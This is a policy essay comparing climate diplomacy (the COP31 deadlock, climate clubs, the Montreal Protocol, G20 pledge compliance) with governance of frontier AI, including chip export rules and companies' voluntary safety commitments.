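| Refused it | EU, Norway, Panama, Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize, and the Environmental Integrity Group (Switzerland, Mexico, South Korea, Georgia, Monaco, Liechtenstein) |
| Said there was no consensus | United Kingdom, Japan, Least Developed Countries |
| Accepted it | Arab Group, African Group, China, India, Philippines, Nepal, Paraguay, Venezuela |
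| Criticised it without taking a side | Brazil |

National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* lists the United Kingdom among the formal objectors. Neither part of the pact passed, which Exame describes as the first such failure since Copenhagen.

The islands that refused gave different reasons. The Marshall Islands objected that the pact's response to passing 1.5 °C would promote more oil and gas. Vanuatu would not accept going past that limit without a credible way back, and Belize said the text took countries further from it. Adding the words "fossil fuels" would probably not have satisfied all three.

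The COP adopted a separate decision on measuring progress in adaptation, but the passage on tripling finance was only in the pact, so refusing the pact meant losing that passage. Mail & Guardian reports that the tripling commitment made a year earlier still stands, without an agreed baseline or a clear way to track it. African countries had criticised the finance passage as too vague but were ready to accept the pact.

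### Rival accounts of the failure

Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels, and that it pressed a developing country in a threatening tone to support a "roadmap" for that transition. Many developing countries disliked the pact's weak terms on finance but were willing to adopt it. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and Third World Network has long criticized rich countries in these talks.

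Speaking in the plenary for all 27 EU members, Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, said a climate decision had to name the main cause of climate change. Others accused the presidency of basing its draft on what oil exporters would accept. WWF-Brasil's Tatiana Oliveira thought the presidency had failed to bring the opposing sides closer together. The Turkish president of the conference, Murat Kurum, had warned before the plenary that whoever caused a deadlock would have to reflect on their role. During the session he told the head of the UN climate secretariat, Simon Stiell, to sit down, and Ghana accused him of disrespect for interrupting its speech on behalf of the African Group.

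The two sides also disagreed about how many countries supported the roadmap. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the EU claimed that 130 countries wanted it, while the groups that did not support it contained more than 100 developing countries. The convention has only 198 parties, so at least 30 countries must have been counted on both sides. Chatterjee and Kung report that AOSIS and the Least Developed Countries were divided. Some members went to the presidency with the EU under the High Ambition Coalition's name, while others went separately to insist that the text include only what everyone accepted.

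That division weakened the islands more than any procedural rule did. In Paris, the United States and Brazil had joined de Brum's coalition. In Antalya, the United States was leaving the convention and Brazil took no side, so the coalition had only the EU and some of the vulnerable countries. The large emitters that accepted the pact had little reason to offer more, since they would also have accepted having no text.

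The Marshall Islands also complained about its allies, which an account blaming Europe alone leaves out. Its delegate Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner said, "Our partners showed up to this COP with empty hands" (quoted in Goodfellow). *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) likewise describes widening rifts over climate finance and equity as well as fossil fuels.

### Panama's demand for majority voting

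On 19 November Panama's environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, wrote to the presidency that his country would formally object to any outcome that failed to meet eight demands. Carbon Brief's *Panama will ‘formally object to’ COP31 outcome* (2026) calls this highly unusual. The demands included a cap on world oil production at current levels and decisions by simple majority when consensus proved impossible.

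Other countries had raised voting earlier in the conference. The proposal by Papua New Guinea and Mexico to amend the convention was still on the agenda, but the opening plenary left it on hold. On 12 November Tuvalu asked for a working group to study voting options. Monaco supported this and the Arab Group opposed it, saying that consensus was the only way forward. The Environmental Integrity Group wanted governments to adopt the draft rules of procedure in full, including the voting rule that parties have left out since 1995. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes these exchanges from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a daily record of the talks.

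But majority voting might have passed the text that Panama refused. The countries that Exame lists as refusing the pact would have had 38 votes, counting each EU member separately. If the United Kingdom, Japan and all 44 Least Developed Countries had joined them, they would have had 84 votes, less than half of the convention's 197 states. Under a two-thirds rule, 84 votes would have been enough to block the pact, but 38 would not. Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* suggests requiring a seven-eighths majority, in which case 38 votes could have blocked it.

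These totals cover only countries whose positions Exame reported, and countries would bargain differently if they expected a vote. The EU and its allies, for example, could have proposed their own text and sought a majority. Even so, a voting rule is risky for the islands, because it helps them only when most countries share their position and otherwise removes their power to block a decision.

Consensus has not always protected small island states. Climate Home News reports that COP28 adopted its main decision, on fossil fuels, while their delegations were out of the room and could not object.

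The consensus rule remains unlikely to change. Bowen complained that changing it would itself require consensus. Stiell defended the practice by pointing to the Paris Agreement, but said he wanted outside advice on possible reforms. The Indian researcher Indu Murthy warned in National Herald that countries might leave if they repeatedly lost votes.

### Leaving fossil fuels outside the COP

Some countries have pursued the fossil fuel question outside formal UN agreements. COP30 in Brazil ended in 2025 without a formal agreement on a roadmap, so its president, André Corrêa do Lago, announced voluntary roadmaps on fossil fuels and deforestation. DW reports that these were open to every country and were not part of the formal UN deal.

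Colombia and the Netherlands organised the Santa Marta conference of April 2026. Drilled's *COP30 wrap* lists a bloc of 24 countries supporting it. Six are small island states: Fiji, Jamaica, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. The list also includes Australia, Colombia and Mexico, which all produce fossil fuels on a large scale, but not China, India, the United States, Russia or Saudi Arabia.

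The islands no longer need Saudi Arabia's agreement in such a group, and they can talk about production, which the COP has mostly avoided. But they lose their influence over countries that don't join. After COP31, Shiva Gounden of Greenpeace Australia Pacific told Exame that Pacific countries would rely more and more on this process and on the court's opinion. Neither can make a large producer close a mine, though the opinion applies even to producers that never joined.

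### Which of these levers exist in AI?

States without frontier compute could easily form a bloc, since they are the great majority of the UN's members. But the major compute holders don't need any decision from them. At Paris, the large emitters wanted a universal agreement, which gave the islands leverage because they could withhold their consent. There is no comparable treaty on frontier AI that requires every state's consent, and a company can train a model without such a treaty.

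Small states would also find it harder to borrow expertise in talks on AI. The evidence on sea-level rise was public, and governments had approved the IPCC's summaries of it line by line. Much of the evidence about the most capable AI systems is held privately by the companies that build them. A bloc of small states would need access to tests and incident reports before it could write proposals as detailed as those of AOSIS.

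Small states have a weaker moral claim over AI than over climate in one respect. Island states can show that they are more threatened by rising seas than most large emitters are. If a frontier AI system escaped control, it would also endanger the countries that built it, so small states could not say that they alone faced ruin. They could still say that others were taking the risk and keeping the profits without asking them.

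Small states that win a majority in the General Assembly could have it ask the court what states owe one another when companies under their control build dangerous AI. The duty to prevent significant harm across borders would be an obvious starting point. But the climate opinion rested on three decades of treaties and agreed science, and AI has much less of either. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. The assembly obtained an opinion on them in 1996, and the nuclear states kept their weapons. In 2014 de Brum's government sued nine of those states over their failure to disarm. The court heard three of the cases and dismissed all three without ruling on the substance.

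A small state can also call a meeting. Barbados and the United Nations held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, the day after COP31 closed. The summit had no negotiated outcome, so participants could not demand concessions in return for letting a text be adopted.

Barbados has had some success with this kind of diplomacy before. It put clauses in its own bonds that let it suspend payments after a natural disaster, then campaigned for other lenders to offer them, and the World Bank began offering them to small states in 2023. Each lender could adopt the clause on its own at little cost. But a compute holder that limited its own frontier AI would give its rivals an advantage, so Barbados would be asking for much more.

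## Would trade penalties make a climate club work?

Governments keep many international promises because of reciprocity, since if one side breaks its promise, the other can do the same. A country that breaks a trade deal may face higher tariffs from its partner, and those tariffs need not hurt other countries. This doesn't work for emissions. If Canada missed its target and Japan retaliated by emitting more, the extra warming would harm every country, including Japan, and Canada would bear only a small part of the harm.

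The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls reciprocity in trade "club reciprocity" and reciprocity in climate treaties "collective reciprocity". In a climate treaty, the main threat to a country that breaks its promise is that the whole treaty will fail. The threat weakens as more countries join, because one country's departure is less likely to make the treaty fail. The paper concludes that collective reciprocity can support only low-cost cooperation in small groups, whereas limiting climate change requires costly emissions cuts by many countries.

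A treaty can avoid this problem by adding a benefit that members can deny to a single country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offers help with civilian nuclear power. A climate club in the narrow sense would use access to its members' markets as that benefit.

### Nordhaus's model

William Nordhaus set out the best-known design in *Climate Clubs*, his 2015 presidential address to the American Economic Association. He starts with the case where there is no agreement. In the simplest version, each country sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the global damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If that damage is $25 and a country has 10% of world output, it charges $2.50. Given the actual sizes of economies, the average price would be about 12% of the efficient level.

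Agreements without penalties improve on this only slightly. Two countries both gain if each takes account of the damage its emissions do to the other. But as more countries join, the agreed carbon price rises further above what each would choose alone, and leaving becomes more attractive. In the model, ten identical countries form five separate pairs, and the carbon price is one-fifth of the efficient level.

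Members of Nordhaus's club must keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target. They also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, but not on imports from each other.

He tested this with 15 regions, including China, the EU and tropical Africa, using 2011 figures. He combined four target prices with 11 tariff rates, from 0% to 10%, and set each target price equal to the global damage per tonne. A club counted as stable only if no region or group of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

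Fifteen regions can form 32,768 different clubs. The computer started with one club, picked some regions at random and switched them in or out. If the switch made those regions better off, it kept the new club and tried again, until it found no further improvement. This produced a stable club in 38 of the 44 cases, while in the other six the membership kept changing.

| Target price per tonne | Regions joining without a tariff | Regions joining with a tariff |
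|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | None | All 15 at 2% or more |
| $25 | None | Nine at 1%; all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | None | About three at 2%, but unstable; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | None | About four at 9%, but unstable; fewer than 15 even at 10% |

The tariff works well only for moderate cuts. If every region joined, a $50 carbon price would reduce emissions by 36% and a $100 price by 72%. But the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target price, while the cost of facing the tariff does not, so at $100 most regions prefer to pay the tariff. At medium tariff rates, the average world carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one.

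### When does joining pay?

Suppose joining would cost a country $4 billion a year, after subtracting what it gains from reduced warming, and it exports $150 billion a year to club members. If it stays out and bears the whole burden of a 1% tariff, it loses $1.5 billion a year. It gains by joining once the tariff exceeds about 2.7% (4 ÷ 150).

In Nordhaus's example, with a $25 target and the other rich countries already in the club, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. Joining would save it $15.6 billion in trade losses and bring in $36.7 billion from tariffs on countries still outside. Most of the trade incentive in this example therefore comes from charging tariffs on non-members, and there are fewer non-members as the club grows.

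In the model, the US gains $23 billion a year from a 2% tariff even when it is the club's only member. A government could collect similar gains from a tariff without any climate policy. Governments don't all do this partly because they expect other countries to retaliate, but Nordhaus assumes no retaliation.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the simplified example, if the outsider retaliates with its own tariffs and gains $2 billion a year from them, the club's tariff must exceed 4% to make joining worthwhile. If the outsider doesn't retaliate but buyers in member countries pay half of the club's tariff through higher prices, the threshold is about 5.3%. With no other change, if the outsider exports only $40 billion to members, the threshold is 10%.

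This last case matters most for large states that sell mainly at home or to other outsiders. Across the 40 versions of Nordhaus's club that included a tariff, Canada joined in 88%, China in 63% and India in 53%. South Africa, with its carbon-intensive economy, joined in 45%.

Falkner and colleagues think high carbon tariffs would be more likely to provoke retaliation or legal challenges than to attract major emitters. World Trade Organization rules normally require a member to charge all other members the same tariff on a given product. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to allow the penalty and forbid retaliation, rather than fitting his club into the existing exceptions. But under the organization's founding agreement, an amendment to the equal-treatment rule takes effect only if every member accepts it. A waiver needs the support of three-quarters of members, and governments normally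 grant waivers by consensus. The club is designed to avoid the universal climate talks, but it could still need approval from a trade body with nearly universal membership.

Nordhaus may also underestimate what countries will do without penalties. When he started the model with Kyoto's original group of industrialised countries and no tariff, the group always collapsed, and he concluded that the protocol was "doomed from the start". But the EU kept its targets through both Kyoto periods. His model leaves out domestic politics and concern for other countries, which may help explain the difference. He presents the club as an extended example rather than a specific proposal, and warns that it could endanger open trade.

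### The Climate Club without a penalty

Germany proposed a climate club during its 2022 presidency of the G7. According to RIFS's *A G7 Climate Club to Booster Transatlantic Relations?* (2022), the original plan included a common carbon price and possibly a common border tax on outsiders. But the United States had no national carbon price and little sign of the Republican support needed for one. Germany also wanted countries from the Global South to join and receive financial help, which fitted poorly with an exclusive club. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made finding new fuel supplies more urgent.

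In June 2022 G7 leaders endorsed an "open, cooperative" club consistent with international rules. The G7's *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022), agreed that December, describe a discussion forum focused on industries such as steel and cement. Members commit to carrying out the Paris Agreement and reaching net zero around mid-century. They compare policies, discuss leakage and look for common definitions of near-zero-emission materials. The terms require no carbon price and impose no tariff on outsiders.

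Thirty-six countries launched the club on 1 December 2023, according to the International Energy Agency, which helps run its secretariat. The club is a discussion forum, despite its name. Its common definitions could matter if governments later use them in trade rules. Its terms also allow a few members to move ahead without the rest.

### The EU's carbon border levy

The EU has come closer to a trade penalty by acting alone. Its carbon border levy covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. During a trial period, importers only had to report emissions. For goods imported since January 2026, they must also buy certificates covering the emissions from production, with purchases starting in 2027. The certificate price is linked to the EU's own carbon market, and importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. The charge starts low and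 increases until 2034, as the EU withdraws free emission permits from its own producers.

An exporting country can therefore reduce the levy by pricing carbon at home. But as *AI4GCC* (2023) points out, the levy does not affect large parts of that country's economy. For a similar reason, Nordhaus rejected this kind of charge for his club. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a levy on exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. The EU designed its levy mainly to prevent leakage, which requires less than persuading other countries to make deep cuts.

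Russia challenged the levy at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. India and China have criticised it as a unilateral trade barrier. Developing countries also raised the dispute at the climate talks, and countries at COP30 agreed to hold a series of dialogues on trade. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU promised the United States extra flexibility on the levy.

Some trading partners have also expanded carbon pricing. In 2025 China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to create a carbon market. The levy probably encouraged both, but China had planned to expand its market before the EU adopted the levy. The early reaction suggests that trade pressure can encourage carbon pricing but can also provoke legal and political resistance.

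### A coalition with an entry condition

The EU and two large developing economies, China and Brazil, formally launched the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets in Florence on 7 May 2026, and Germany and New Zealand joined them there, according to ICAP's *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* (2026). Souto and Otero, in *Carbon Market Coalition Welcomes 18 Member Countries at COP30*, report that membership is voluntary and open to new participants.

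The Brussels Times' *EU, Brazil, China unite for stricter carbon controls, offsets, and emissions cuts* reports that a country needs a nationwide carbon market or carbon tax to join the coalition, a stricter condition than the G7's club sets. But the declaration published by the Brazilian government calls the coalition "a collaborative initiative for exchange", which would cover subjects such as carbon pricing and ways of measuring emissions.

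Wikipedia's *Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* describes a more demanding version, which would have a shrinking limit on emissions and a border charge that members ran together. This would be much closer to Nordhaus's club. Members would first have to agree on how to divide the limit, and China's carbon price has been far below the EU's.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty open to every country, included a trade penalty. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, parties had to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty. They later had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries and restrict imports of some products that contained them. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

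The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions alone did not bring in China and India, which objected to the cost of replacing the chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and these countries also had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state has since ratified the protocol, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

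Nordhaus left payments between members out of his model because a majority can always propose a new division that favours itself. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided this kind of open-ended argument by limiting payments to agreed extra costs.

The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem than a climate treaty would. A few companies made most CFCs, and substitutes became available fairly quickly. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace, so a similar trade penalty might not be enough.

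*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* finds that the Montreal Protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment sharply reduced participants' HFC emissions, while the same methods show no effect from Kyoto or Paris. The paper attributes the difference to Montreal's club reciprocity. But Kigali's ban on trading HFCs with non-parties starts only in 2033, so any effect of the ban so far must come from countries preparing for it. Some participants, including the EU, also had their own HFC limits before the amendment.

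### What could replace the tariff in AI?

A group of major compute holders could require countries to accept safety rules in exchange for access to advanced chips, frontier models or its members' markets. Withholding chips would resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions more than Nordhaus's tariff, because a country without enough chips would struggle to build frontier AI, while a country that pays a tariff can keep emitting.

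The United States tried something similar in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule dividing countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits, which they could ease by accepting security conditions, and rivals such as China were largely shut out. In May 2025, before most of the rule applied, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, partly because the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries. The conditions were mainly meant to keep chips and models away from rivals, so the rule would not have tested whether countries would accept limits on their own AI in return for chips.

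Nordhaus's work suggests why such a penalty may be hard to maintain. In his model, members gain from charging the tariff, so they have no reason to stop. But refusing to sell chips costs a member's own companies money, and they will press for exceptions. The refusal also encourages outsiders to develop their own chips. Chips already delivered keep working, and nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has released it for download.

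Chip restrictions would put the most pressure on countries that depend on imported chips, but many of those countries have little frontier compute to limit. A state that designs its own chips or controls part of the supply chain could resist, much as a large economy that trades little with a climate club can ignore its tariff.

Access to markets could influence developers in those states. The EU's AI Act already sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. But like the carbon border levy, it mainly applies to what companies sell there, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

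Nordhaus also assumes that each extra tonne of emissions does about the same damage. He notes that a club could be unstable if damage became catastrophic past some threshold, but he did not model that case. Some AI risks may have such a threshold, and a single developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A climate club with 13 of 15 regions could still prevent most of the damage from emissions, but an AI club that left out two states with frontier compute might not prevent a catastrophe.

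## Have G20 climate pledges been kept, and what does that say about AI pledges?

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. Its members produce about three-quarters of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). G20 leaders have made climate promises at every summit since 2009, but a member that breaks one faces no penalty. Governments' promises on AI are mostly similar. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes governments' international commitments on AI as soft law, meaning that they have no legal force.

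### How researchers score a summit promise

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has tracked G20 promises since the first leaders' summit in 2008. Its method comes from the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Analysts first count the commitments in the leaders' declaration. A commitment must be a specific, collective promise of future action, so "we pledge" normally counts and "we welcome" does not.

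*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) covers 13 of the 174 commitments made in Rio. The researchers choose important commitments from across the agenda, but they also prefer ones that members can at least partly carry out within a year and that analysts can measure. The average score therefore may not represent the other 161.

For each promise, analysts search public sources for what every member did between the summit where it was made and the next one. Full compliance earns +1, partial compliance or work in progress earns 0, and failure earns −1. They convert the average to a percentage by adding 1 and multiplying by 50, so a group in which every member complied partially would score 50%.

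The one-year window is awkward for longer promises. If leaders promised in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, under the manual they would be expected to raise $20 billion in the first year, with each member providing its share. A member gets −1 if analysts find no evidence of compliance. A government can get credit for fulfilling a promise by chance, because analysts don't have to prove that the summit caused the action.

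### What a climate score of 67% means

At Rio, leaders recognised the need for "deep, rapid and sustained reductions in greenhouse gas emissions" in line with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The analysts treated this as a promise to act. They judged that nine members complied fully, ten complied partially and two (Argentina and Russia) did not comply. The average score is (9 − 2) ÷ 21, or +0.33, which converts to 67%, although fewer than half of the members complied fully.

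The analysts scored what governments did about emissions and did not check whether emissions fell. Any action during the period counted as "rapid". A member could earn partial compliance through weak action on most parts of the promise, and Wu and Kaur give official statements and bilateral meetings as examples. The United States received partial compliance. It had funded some low-emission technologies, but it had also announced $625 million for the coal industry and cancelled about $7.6 billion in awards for energy projects, many of them clean.

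A government can support wind farms and coal mines in the same year, so a country can score highly while its emissions rise. China complied fully by this measure and Russia not at all, but preliminary figures reported by NDTV show that China's emissions rose in 2025 and Russia's fell. One year's emissions are not a fair test of policy either, because they also depend on the weather and the economy.

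### Climate compared with other subjects

The G20 Research Group found average compliance of 65% for the 22 climate commitments it had assessed up to 2016. By 2018 the average was 69% for 29 commitments, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *G20 performance on climate change*. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) gives 70% for 55 assessments, the latest from the 2020 summit. The average may have risen because members complied better or because analysts chose easier promises.

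Compliance with climate pledges is close to the G20's average of 71% for all subjects. Kirton, who directs the group, reports 81% for macroeconomic policy, 67% for trade and investment, and 60% for crime and corruption. Scores vary more within climate. Up to 2018, members scored 82% on adapting to climate change but only 56% on climate finance, where compliance usually means paying for something abroad.

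Kirton also lists features that go with higher scores. For climate, they include a short deadline, a reference to the UN climate body and a meeting of the responsible ministers. These are correlations, and leaders may set short deadlines mainly for things they already plan to do.

The G20's recent promises have few such features. The G20 Research Group counted 195 commitments at the 2025 Johannesburg summit. Most were promises to continue existing work, and very few required members to monitor or report on what they did. The United States stayed away from that summit. It then took over the presidency for 2026 and excluded the subjects covered by the environment and climate working group, according to T20 South Africa's *G20*.

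### The promise to end fossil fuel subsidies

In Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders promised to "phase out over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies that encourage wasteful consumption". They made an exception for helping poor people pay for energy. The pledge was more specific than most G20 climate promises, but the leaders did not define "inefficient" or say when the medium term would end.

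Each government could therefore decide what the promise covered. The United Kingdom has long said it has no fossil fuel subsidies, although the OECD's inventory includes British tax reliefs for oil and gas producers. Canada published its own test in 2023, under which a subsidy does not count as inefficient if it meets any one of six conditions, such as supporting Indigenous participation in fossil fuel businesses.

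In 2013 the G20 agreed on voluntary peer reviews of fossil fuel subsidies. Each country under review listed its own subsidies, and officials from other governments and the OECD commented on the list. China and the United States published the first reviews in 2016, Germany and Mexico followed in 2017, and Indonesia and Italy in 2019. The reviews made some subsidies easier to see, but the reviewers could not make a country end them. Most of those on the US list were tax breaks for producers, which only Congress could repeal.

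The International Energy Agency (IEA), the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publish worldwide totals, which differ mainly because they count different things:

| Estimate | What it counts | World total |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | The gap between what consumers pay and the market price of the fuel | About $620 billion in 2023 |
| OECD, with IEA data | The same gap in some countries, plus government spending and tax breaks for consumers and producers | About $1.1 trillion in 2023 |
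| IMF, explicit subsidies | Fuel sold for less than it costs to supply | $1.3 trillion in 2022 |
| IMF, all subsidies | Explicit subsidies, plus uncharged costs such as air pollution and climate damage, and forgone consumption taxes | $7 trillion in 2022 |

By the IEA's measure, subsidies were about $312 billion in 2009, roughly half the 2023 figure. But this measure depends heavily on fuel prices. If a government fixes the petrol price, the subsidy grows whenever oil gets more expensive, even if policy stays the same. The IEA's total fell to about $180 billion in 2020, when oil was cheap, and passed $1 trillion in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

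Some governments did reform. India stopped controlling diesel prices in 2014, and Indonesia ended most of its petrol subsidies in 2015. Both wanted to save public money, and falling oil prices made the change less painful for drivers. The G20 promise may have helped, but both governments had good reasons to act without it.

Larionova (2012) also scored this promise on the same three-point scale in *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation*, as part of a review of seven areas of G20 work. She did not estimate the effect of the members' actions.

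G7 leaders did set a date in 2016, calling for an end to inefficient subsidies by 2025. But they did not agree on a definition of "inefficient" either, so a government could keep subsidies that others considered inefficient and still claim to have met the deadline.

### Promises to the G20 and pledges under Paris

The subsidy promise was the G20's own, but many of its other climate promises repeat the Paris Agreement. For example, G20 leaders reaffirmed the Paris temperature goal in their Johannesburg declaration, quoted by the climate think tank E3G. G20 scores on such promises therefore partly measure how members are carrying out a universal agreement, so the smaller group should not get all the credit.

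Under the Paris Agreement, each country must report its progress towards its NDC every two years, and technical experts review the report. Elliott (2026) discusses the first round of reports in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*. An NDC usually has a number and a date, so outsiders can compare it with expected emissions.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' climate pledges with their policies every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The 2024 edition estimated that under existing policies the G20 would together miss their 2030 pledges by about 1 billion tonnes. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the 2026 edition finds that the worldwide gap between pledges and policies appears to have narrowed, but largely because UNEP removed the US pledge from the calculation after the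 United States left the Paris Agreement. Governments have otherwise made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

A country can also be on course for its NDC because it chose an easy target. Turkey set its 2030 target as a reduction from projected growth, so it can meet the target while its emissions keep rising. UNEP estimates that current policies worldwide would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, and that fully implementing the latest pledges, followed by similar efforts, would lower that only to 2.6 °C.

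### What governments and companies have promised on AI

The main promises on frontier AI come from companies, although governments arranged them. In October 2023 the G7 published the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks before release, reporting a system's limitations and protecting it from theft, but sets no measurable standard for most of them.

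In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them, so outsiders learn less from the scheme than from the Paris system, in which experts at least review the reports.

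The companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at first, and four more joined later. They included Chinese and Emirati developers as well as the largest American ones. Each company promised to:

- publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable
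- refrain from developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot have caused them to start. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others published theirs in the last days before the deadline, which suggests the deadline made a difference. xAI released a draft in time and a finished version six months later.

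Governments did worse with a similar task. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks ahead of the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained none, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

### How researchers have scored the companies

The safety frameworks that AI companies have published fall short of an outside standard. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the 12 frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the companies scored between 8% and 35%. The companies had not promised to meet these criteria, so the scores don't show whether they kept their word.

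Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to testing compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored 16 companies that had accepted eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

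A company that scores zero here may have acted without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The analysts who score G20 pledges also treat missing evidence as failure, but governments publish budgets and laws that outsiders can check. Better disclosure could raise AI companies' scores without any change in safety.

The scores of about 50% for AI companies and 70% for G20 climate promises do not show that governments are more reliable, because the two are scored differently. A G20 member that partially complies with every promise scores 50%, and it could partially comply with the Rio climate promise largely through statements and meetings. The studies of companies use more detailed checklists.

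Unclear definitions have already led to a dispute over an AI pledge. In March 2025 Google let the public use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model but did not publish a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and had called the early release experimental. The commitments did not specify whether safety information had to be ready before an experimental release, much as the G20 had not specified which subsidies were inefficient.

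### Did clearer promises work better?

The promises in this table differ in how easily outsiders can check them and in what happens if someone breaks them:

| Promise | Clear measure and date | Outside review | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto targets, 2008–2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a country could leave | All 36 full participants complied, nine by using allowances or credits |
| Paris NDCs | Usually | Yes | No | G20 members together were behind their 2030 pledges in UNEP's 2024 report |
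| G20 subsidy promise | No | Voluntary; six members by 2019 | No | Some reforms, but large subsidies remain |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework | Yes | None required | No | 12 of 20 companies by the end of 2025 |
| Seoul promise to stop at a threshold | Each company sets its own | None required | No | Hard to judge from outside |

Some promises with a clear measure and a date failed, but outsiders could tell when they did. Outsiders could see that eight companies had published no framework, while they still disagree about which countries have kept the subsidy promise. Independent review helps when the reviewers can choose what to examine, but in the G20's peer reviews, each country largely set the scope of its own review.

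The effect of penalties is harder to determine. Kyoto had one, and every country that stayed in complied, but many had easy targets and Canada left before it could face the penalty. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. This would explain how most countries can keep a strict promise without it causing large cuts. The argument applies to AI companies too, since three of the 12 frameworks were written before the companies promised to write them.

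The record on AI pledges is shorter than the one on climate pledges and covers easier steps. Publishing a document costs a company much less than abandoning a model it has spent billions on. The companies also choose their own thresholds and run many of the tests themselves, so outsiders may not know when the promise to stop should apply. A high rate of publication is therefore weak evidence that companies would stop.

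Laws have begun to add penalties. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, up to a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell whether these penalties will make companies keep promises they would otherwise have broken.

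## Which approach reduced emissions?

No forum has yet brought world emissions down. They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). These rates imply that emissions are now about 1.6 times their 1990 level. The 2025 total was 58.4 billion tonnes, slightly less than in 2024, but the margin of error is plus or minus 5.5 billion tonnes. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

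Growth slowed after governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, but the agreement may not be the reason. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that emissions rose by 2.3% in 2024, more than four times the average annual rate of the 2010s, which was therefore below 0.6%. The decade was more than half over when governments adopted the agreement, and growth since 2016 has been no slower than the 2010s average, although the figures for the two periods come from different editions of UNEP's report.

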